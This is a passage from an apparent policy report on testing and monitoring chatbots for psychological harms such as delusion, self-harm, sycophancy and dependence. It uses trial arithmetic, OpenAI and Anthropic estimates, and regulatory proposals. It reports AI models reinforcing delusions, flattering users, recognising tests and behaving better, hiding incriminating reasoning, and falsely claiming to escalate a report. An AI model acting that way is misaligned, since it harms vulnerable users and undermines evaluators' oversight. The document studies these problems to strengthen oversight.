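On self-harm, the share of messages that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. It promised to monitor the model and investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have been unrealistically difficult, or the experiments may have been too small to reveal a rare problem. OpenAI's account of the experiments gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

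OpenAI has continued to use these simulations. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in October, include them alongside MentalHealthBench.

Independent tests are better than system cards for comparing OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic or Google, because each company chooses the prompts and policies behind its own system cards. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model versions from several companies, based on more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, which helped make the simulated users realistic.

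The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, the range was 69% to 82%. Newer models almost never endorsed suicide, but they would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

Most outside tests, including SIM-VAIL, reach the model through the developer interface instead of the app that people use. Transluce tested the apps too and found that they were not generally safer, apart from showing banners that point users to help. This makes the outside tests more relevant to ordinary users, at least for recent models.

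### Whether the scores predict harm

A good score means raters approved of the replies, but nobody has yet shown that people who use higher-scoring chatbots fare better. Economides and colleagues recommend automated ratings before release, but note that only data on user outcomes can validate those ratings. The best check would be to randomly assign people to chatbots with different scores and follow them for some weeks.

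The trial by Kirk and colleagues came close to this. Its results suggest that a score for relationship-seeking might predict attachment but not depression. Likewise, in experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the number of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict changes in belief.

There are too few chatbots to rely on comparing the average outcomes of their existing users, although this would be cheaper. With nine chatbots, a correlation between score and outcome would have to be at least 0.67 to be statistically significant. Lonely people may also prefer certain chatbots, so differences in outcomes may not be caused by the chatbots themselves.

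When many scores are combined into one, the result can also depend on how each score is weighted. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, rated ten models on 809 measures of whether they help or harm people. The automated ratings agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the cases that experts reviewed, but the models' ranking changed with the weight given to each measure. If a law used a combined score, whoever set the weights would partly decide which companies passed.

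A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real user. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised the audit, but more recent models may be better at recognising tests. OpenAI lists awareness of being evaluated as a limitation of its alignment tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness.

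OpenAI checks whether a model recognises that it is being tested by examining the reasoning it writes before it answers. However, a model could recognise a test without mentioning it there, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by continuing real conversations, with the users' permission, instead of inventing new ones. Comparing test results with behaviour after release would also help show whether the model acted differently during testing.

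### How many people a trial needs

Trials avoid these problems because they measure people, but they need enough of them. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With the usual 5% two-sided significance test and two equal groups, the number required is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect size in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance test, and 0.84 comes from the power. Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed.

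| Effect to detect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 60 |
| 0.2 | About 400 |
| 0.1 | About 1,600 |
| 0.05 | About 6,300 |

A short trial can reach these numbers fairly easily, since each person takes part for less than an hour. A trial that lasts weeks costs much more per person, and people drop out. Still, the French trial of personal conversations with AI had 12,365 participants, about enough to detect an effect of 0.05.

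Measuring loneliness beforehand reduces the number of people a study needs. If initial and final loneliness have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the initial scores cuts the number by about half, so 3,200 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.05. Without that adjustment, a company would need about 6,900 people per group to show by an equivalence test that an effect is smaller than 0.05, even if the true effect were zero. This is slightly more than it would need to detect an effect of 0.05 without the adjustment.

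Rare harms require far larger trials. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance that a trial with n people contains no case is:

chance of no case = (1 − p)ⁿ

If cases occur in 0.07% of people, a company would need a trial of about 4,300 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

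The same calculation gives the rule of three. If no cases occur in a trial with n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. A company that tests a companion on 1,000 people and finds no psychosis can rule out a rate above about 0.3%, but a rate of 0.3% among a million users would be 3,000 people.

A case of psychosis does not show that the product caused it, because some people would have become psychotic anyway. A trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to detect a doubling in the rate from 0.07% to 0.14%, or from about 24 cases in one group to 48 in the other. Detecting the effect of the hypothetical System B, which raised the share of very distressed users from 2.28% to 2.32%, would require about 1.5 million people per group.

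A trial needs fewer participants if researchers recruit people they know are vulnerable. If 7% of people with a history of psychosis would have symptoms during a trial anyway, about 300 such people per group would be enough to detect a doubling. But if the chatbot did double the rate, the trial would cause about 21 extra cases among vulnerable people, so a review board might well refuse it. Simulated users are most useful here, because a company can learn how its chatbot responds to delusions without endangering anyone.

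### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company releases a product to a few users, measures what happens, and expands only if the results are acceptable. If it chooses these users at random and keeps the others on the old version, the rollout is also a randomised trial. Results from volunteers are less informative because volunteers tend to be keener on the product than other users.

A company with a billion users can easily get a large sample from a staged rollout, but even 1% of its users is ten million people, far more than it needs. If a new feature doubled the 0.07% rate, releasing it to ten million people would add about 7,000 cases, while a first stage of 34,000 would add about 24 and have an 80% chance of detecting the problem. The size of the first stage should therefore depend on the smallest effect the company wants to detect, rather than being a fixed percentage of users. A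 small companion app with 20,000 users couldn't reliably detect such a doubling even if it released the feature to all of them.

Tests before release won't detect psychological influence if the company measures the wrong things. In small comparisons before release, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. None of these measures loneliness or time spent with friends, so the company would have to survey people. It would also have to make each stage long enough for dependence to develop.

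The company should also decide in advance which results would stop the rollout. Otherwise, managers who want to release the product may accept a worrying result.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed most of its tests. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, newer data and users' feedback. One change made thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings part of the reward, the score a model is trained to raise. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

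The model generally did well in tests without users, including tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The small number of users in the comparison test seemed to like the new version.

Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". They did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions because users had responded well.

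The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The comparison with users could not have caught the problem, because people often approve of sycophancy. Testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

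OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests with users looked good.

The August 2026 release of GPT-5.6 Sol tested that last promise. A simulated test showed a significant decline in performance on self-harm, while experiments with users gave good results, and OpenAI again relied on the user experiments. It had a better reason this time, because it had checked those experiments for undesirable replies as well as user approval. But a company that makes such decisions alone can always find a reason to trust the more convenient result, so outsiders should at least be able to see the numbers.

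### How regulators test drugs for abuse

Drug regulation is a precedent for assessing dependence before a product goes on sale. In the United States, a company normally has to study the abuse potential of a new drug that acts on the brain before selling it. Researchers check whether the drug acts on the body as known drugs of abuse do, and whether rats will press a lever to get more of it.

If these results are worrying, a few dozen experienced recreational drug users take the new drug, a placebo and a known drug of abuse on different days, without knowing which is which. They rate how much they like each one and say whether they would take it again. To test for physical dependence, researchers stop giving the drug after a period of regular use and look for withdrawal symptoms. The government uses the results to help decide how tightly to control the drug.

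A company could test an AI companion in a similar way. It could give adults who are prone to loneliness either the new companion or an existing one known to be hard to quit, then take it away after a month and see who struggles. Zhao and colleagues showed that people will agree to have AI assistants blocked for two weeks, although their participants mostly used ChatGPT for work. Comparing the new companion with a known product would also make the result easier to interpret than a score of 2.1 on a dependence scale by itself.

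But a drug's molecule stays the same, while companies often update their chatbots, so repeating a month-long trial for every update is impractical. Companies could run cheap tests on every update and repeat the trial only when the test scores change by more than a fixed amount. This would work only if the scores predicted dependence.

The effect of a chatbot also depends more on the user. People react differently to the same pill, but an AI companion gives each person a different conversation, partly in response to what they reveal. A trial with a few dozen people would sample very few of these conversations. Testers can't rely on how much people like the product at first, because in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, liking faded while separation distress grew. They also have no equivalent of the rats, since a simulated user can't become dependent.

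### Approval and recall

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) proposes regulating AI companions much as the United States regulates drugs and medical devices. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product has working safeguards, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. American law now treats software as a medical device only if its makers intend a medical use. Bernstein would instead base regulation on a product's effect on health.

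Since many companions are already on the market, Bernstein considers recall the most urgent measure. A government agency would have the power to order a harmful companion off the market until its maker fixed it. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, but companies cooperate partly because regulators could force them to. Carmakers already fix some defects through remote software updates, and a companion's maker could disable a harmful feature the same way. Companies would also have to report harmful effects and changes in how people use their products.

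Bernstein's best argument is that a company that makes its AI companion less absorbing may lose users to a rival that doesn't, so no company can safely act alone. A rule that applies to all of them removes this disadvantage. She also argues that waiting for better evidence is not neutral, because companies are meanwhile testing their products on every user.

The main difficulty is deciding what companies would have to prove. If displacing relationships means reducing social contact by at least 0.2 standard deviations, a company could rule that out with a two-group trial of about 860 people. If the threshold is 0.05, the trial would need nearly 14,000. Bernstein does not set a threshold, and without one an agency could approve almost everything or almost nothing. Neither trial would reveal a harm that affects one user in 10,000.

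Large trials would also favour large companies such as OpenAI, because the maker of a small companion app probably could not afford one. Bernstein answers the complaint that testing is a burden by saying that companies already collect data on their users. They do record hours of use and clicks, but few know how often their users see friends, and before launch there are no users to collect data on.

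Another objection is that testing would take too long. Drug approval takes years, and a chatbot that spent three years in testing would be obsolete by the time it went on sale. People who might have benefited from it would also have to wait. Bernstein replies that a refusal is rarely final. More than a third of drug applications first get a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that apply again eventually succeed. This reply addresses the fear of permanent bans better than the objection about delay.

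Bernstein also argues that the bills to keep minors away from AI companions are really recalls, because a company could return to the market with a safer design. But an agency usually recalls a particular product after finding a defect in it, whereas these bills cover a whole category without examining each product. If the law treats simulated companionship itself as the defect, no redesign would let a company sell companions to teenagers again. Legislators may have good reasons to forbid these products, but they should defend the bills as bans.

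Approval before release makes the most sense for a narrow group of products, such as AI companions for minors, where the possible harm is serious and adults' freedom to choose is not at stake. The agency could first approve a limited rollout and let the company expand it as results came in, which would shorten the delay and produce better evidence than a small trial. For general chatbots that adults use mostly for work, cheaper tests and giving the agency power to order changes seem more proportionate.

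Bernstein notes that adults in intimate relationships with AI companions have been greatly distressed when an update changed the companion's personality. She takes this as a reason to act before more people become attached, but it is also a reason to warn existing users before a recall.

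## Monitoring after release

After release, a company can search its records of millions of conversations for harms that are too rare or develop too slowly to appear in a trial.

### Counting distressed users

Before a company can estimate how many users are emotionally dependent on its chatbot, it has to define dependence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes guides that distinguish healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

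The company then builds a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. In recent studies this is usually a language model with written instructions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used 25 classifiers, one of which checked whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name such as "honey". Ideally, clinicians label a sample of conversations so that the company can see how often the classifier agrees with them. The company then runs the classifier on a much larger sample, counts the users who had at least one flagged conversation in a week, and divides by the number of people who used the chatbot that week.

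Clinicians often disagree with each other. Those who worked with OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable. The company's announcement gives no figure for how accurately its classifiers identify users in distress, although its estimates depend on that accuracy.

Counting users who have at least one flagged conversation in a week can also exaggerate problems among heavy users. If the classifier wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, someone with two conversations a week has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, while someone with 50 has about a 5% chance. Phang and colleagues largely avoided this by calculating the share of each person's conversations that a classifier flagged.

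### How false alarms swamp a rare category

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and one in 1,000 shows signs of psychosis in a given week. A classifier detects 80% of these people and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With signs of psychosis | 1,000 | 800 |
| Without | 999,000 | 4,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,795 |

The company would report a rate of 0.58%, nearly six times the true one, and only 14% of the flagged users would really show signs of psychosis. If it knew the classifier's error rates, it could correct the estimate:

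true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the correction gives (0.58% − 0.5%) ÷ (80% − 0.5%), or 0.1%. But a small mistake about the false-alarm rate can greatly change the result. If the company thought the rate was 0.4%, it would get 0.23%, more than double the true figure. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points, clinicians would have to review the conversations of about 76,000 people who show no signs of psychosis.

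It's easier to have clinicians check a few hundred of the flagged users and apply the share who are real cases, about 14%, to everyone flagged. That estimate omits the 200 people the classifier missed, who make up about one in 5,000 of the 994,000 unflagged users.

OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to detect enough real cases. If the 0.07% it reported for psychosis and mania is the share of users its classifiers flagged, its false-alarm rate can't be above 0.07%, which would be very good. But even a false-alarm rate of 0.035% would mean that half of the flagged users were flagged wrongly. Missed cases make the estimate too low, so the true share could be higher or lower than 0.07%.

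### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added to get a total. Platformer calculated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time was 560,000 people. On the same basis, 0.15% would be 1.2 million.

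OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced policy-breaking replies by 65% in conversations about mental health or self-harm, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. These figures measure the chatbot's behaviour, not whether fewer users became suicidal or dependent. The company warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods and users changed, so a later figure of 0.1% for psychosis or mania would not be enough to show that the problem had grown.

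Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, found that emotional use of ChatGPT varied widely among heavy users of its advanced voice mode. Starting in late 2024, they identified people who ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on any given day and followed them. Among about 6,000 who mostly spoke English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional content, but a small number triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. Over the three months of the study, emotional content stayed level or declined for most people but rose for a few. Because the study covered only heavy users of one feature, it does not show how common emotional use is on ChatGPT as a whole.

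Even a worrying result may not lead to action. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that safety researchers got the idea from the study of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of serious harm to some users. As with a staged rollout, it would help if companies had to decide in advance which findings would require them to act.

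### Anthropic's estimates

In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find ones that might weaken people's judgement or autonomy. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a user's belief that their family was spying on them. They also looked for users who let Claude make their moral judgements or personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages written entirely by Claude.

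A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential for the other two harms was rarer. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

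These estimates depend on ratings that were only roughly accurate. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The model also made plain mistakes. For example, when the researchers looked for people who treated Claude as their master, it included users who had told Claude to call *them* master.

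Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because transcripts rarely show what people did next. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of the latter had sent a message that Claude drafted and then told Claude "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and say so.

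Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of sampled conversations from March and April 2026 sought personal advice. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) cites a November *New York Times* report that the share seeking life advice on ChatGPT is about 15%, based on a document an employee had leaked. The two companies may define advice differently, so the shares may not be comparable.

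| Estimate | What it counts | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 0.07% |
| | The same | Messages | 0.01% |
| | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| | Possible heightened emotional attachment | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| | The same | Messages | 0.03% |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Severe potential to distort reality | Conversations | 0.076% |
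| | Severe vulnerability | Conversations | About 0.3% |
| Anthropic, March and April 2026 | Sycophancy | Conversations seeking personal guidance | 9% |

The 0.07% and 0.076% figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of conversations. For example, if everyone had ten conversations a week, and nobody had more than one that could severely distort their view of reality, the 0.076% of conversations would involve 0.76% of users.

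### Why a rate is not an effect

If 0.07% of a billion users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that is 700,000 people. The chatbot might have caused 100,000 of these cases or prevented another 100,000. The total could also be 700,000 if the chatbot had no effect, because some people in any large population are in distress, and they may be more likely than others to turn to a chatbot. To measure the chatbot's effect, a company has to estimate how many of its users would have shown these signs without the chatbot.

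Logs can mislead, as Phang and colleagues found. On ChatGPT, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text ones. But the researchers found no clear evidence that voice made people more emotional when they analysed conversations from the trial by Fang and colleagues, which had assigned people to voice or text at random. The logs probably differed because people who wanted an emotional conversation chose to speak. A regulator with only the logs might have restricted voice mode without good reason.

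Trends are also hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the rise was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer users may have submitted ratings to complain about simple errors, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the data.

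User ratings would have been a poor warning of potential harm. Users gave conversations with potential for harm more thumbs-up ratings than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They gave fewer thumbs-up ratings than average when they seemed to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

Anthropic says transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead of Claude. It plans to interview people after they receive advice. The interviews would reveal more about what people did, but those interviewed would still have to guess what they would have done without Claude.

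### Turning monitoring into an experiment

A holdout group is a random share of users who keep the old version of a product for months after everyone else has moved to the new one, which turns the release into a long randomised trial.

After release, this method can detect effects far too small for a trial with volunteers to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.077%, a company would need about 2.4 million people in each group, or 0.24% of a billion users. The maker of a small companion app would have too few users for this, but it could still detect larger changes in common problems.

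The company should count everyone it assigned to each group, including people who stopped using the chatbot. If users whose mental health deteriorates leave the app or go into hospital, they disappear from the weekly figures, and the more harmful version may look safer.

A classifier can mislead even in an experiment, because it measures what people write, not how they feel. A warmer chatbot might encourage users to mention suicidal thoughts they already had, which would raise the measured rate without any increase in distress. To check, the company could send both groups the same questionnaire and link the answers to their usage records. Phang and colleagues linked surveys to conversations and found that people who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. But users chose whether to answer the pop-up survey, and the linked analysis covered only about 400 people. Paying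 a random sample of users to respond would give a more representative result.

A gradual release can provide evidence without a permanent holdout. Suppose a feature reaches Ireland in March and New Zealand in June. Between February and May, the share of flagged users rises from 0.070% to 0.085% in Ireland and from 0.068% to 0.078% in New Zealand. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an estimated effect of 0.005 percentage points, provided the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. Randomizing each user's release date would remove the need for that assumption. Either way, the comparison ends in June, so it can't reveal dependence that takes a year to develop.

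Phang and colleagues believe users should know about and agree to experiments on their emotional well-being. This principle is hard to apply to holdout groups, because people who agree may differ from those who don't. As argued in the chapter on ethics review, randomly assigning people to two versions that a company could lawfully release adds no risk if nobody knows which is better. But once the results show that the new version is safer, the company should move the holdout group to it.

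Both groups in a holdout use a chatbot, so it can't measure how using a chatbot affects people compared with not using one. That still requires volunteers who stop using chatbots, like those who gave up AI assistants for two weeks in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

### Data for outside researchers

Only the company can run such experiments on all its users, and it normally decides what to publish. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Researchers could use this data to examine what a recommender showed teenagers, but Article 40 does not let them order the company to run a new experiment.

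The Act mostly does not cover chatbots. Its strongest provisions apply to services that spread content from other people, whereas a chatbot writes its own (Goutbeek, 2026, *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*). OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million average monthly users in the EU, well above the Act's threshold. In April 2026 the European Commission was still considering whether to apply these provisions to the feature. Goutbeek notes that even if it did, they would cover searches but not the conversations in which people become attached.

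European doctors face another obstacle. According to Goutbeek, studying a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would legally make the chatbot a medical device and trigger an approval process, though the same patients can use it at home without one. He proposes exempting this research, which seems sensible as long as an ethics review board still has to approve each study.

Privacy is a good reason to limit access to users' conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked at summaries instead, and privacy rules prevented them from connecting one conversation with the next. This protects users but makes it hard to detect dependence, which develops over many conversations. Human checks are more intrusive. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these prompts contain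 sensitive personal information. When the *New York Times* demanded tens of millions of conversations for a lawsuit, OpenAI objected that they were "highly personal" and came from people with no connection to the case. The objection is fair, although OpenAI also had its own reasons to resist an opponent in court.

A regulator could avoid much of this problem by requiring each company to run the same classifier on its own records and hand over only the counts. Sharma and colleagues published the classifier's instructions so that others could apply them to other companies' chatbots. Independent clinicians would still need to check a sample of the records, perhaps from users who had agreed to it.

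### Annual reports and incident reports

From July 2027, California's companion chatbot law will require operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information, and the office will publish the data.

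The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If one company reports 50,000 and another 5,000, the first may have more users, more users in crisis, or a better classifier. A company whose chatbot never detected suicidal users would report no referrals. The figures would be more useful if companies also had to report how many users they had and how often their classifiers were wrong. The reports also won't cover emotional dependence.

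*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares 12 state laws, all of which require a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Some also require companies to publish the procedure, which lets outsiders test whether the chatbot follows it but not whether the procedure helps users.

Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody had thought to look for. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. With Brooks's permission, Adler analysed more than a million words of the conversation and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages (*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, 2025). Unlike a rate such as 0.07%, one transcript can show in detail how a delusion grew.

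JCOTS found a lack of incident reporting for commercial chatbots, and the existing channels seem unreliable. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it falsely told him it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes the campaign group's attempt to report harmful content. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

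Even a reliable reporting channel would not show how common a harm is. JCOTS mentions that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year, but that number depends on who contacted a reporter and how many cases the reporters had time to check. Reports would also rise after a well-publicised death, whether or not chatbots had become more dangerous. Reports are most useful for deciding what to measure next.

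### Ratings modelled on crash tests

Goutbeek proposes an independent body that would rate AI companions the way Euro NCAP rates cars. Since 1997, Euro NCAP has crashed new cars in tests stricter than the law requires and published the results as star ratings. It can't ban a car, but manufacturers compete for good ratings. After the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and its maker stopped producing it.

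The body would test companions for sycophancy, guilt-inducing farewells, and safety responses that weaken during long conversations. It could repeat the tests in different languages, since a chatbot that is safe in English may be less safe in Latvian. It would not need anyone's private conversations, and parents could use the results to compare products before a child used one. Common Sense Media already publishes such judgements, including the one on ChatGPT for Teens that Bonifacic reported, but a permanent body with public funding could test more products more often.

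The comparison with cars has limits. A chatbot may change after it is tested, whereas a car, like a drug, stays much the same. A chatbot may also recognise that it is being tested, which a car can't do. Market pressure could be weaker too, because many users prefer a sycophantic chatbot, while hardly anyone wants a car that protects them poorly in a crash. Ratings would probably influence parents and schools more than lonely adults choosing for themselves.

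Evidence from real accidents also supports Euro NCAP's ratings. Goutbeek cites research in which injuries were 23% less likely to be serious in five-star cars than in two-star cars. Researchers needed records of crashes and injuries for that study. To find out whether a five-star AI companion is safer than a two-star one, they would need comparable records of what happens to users.
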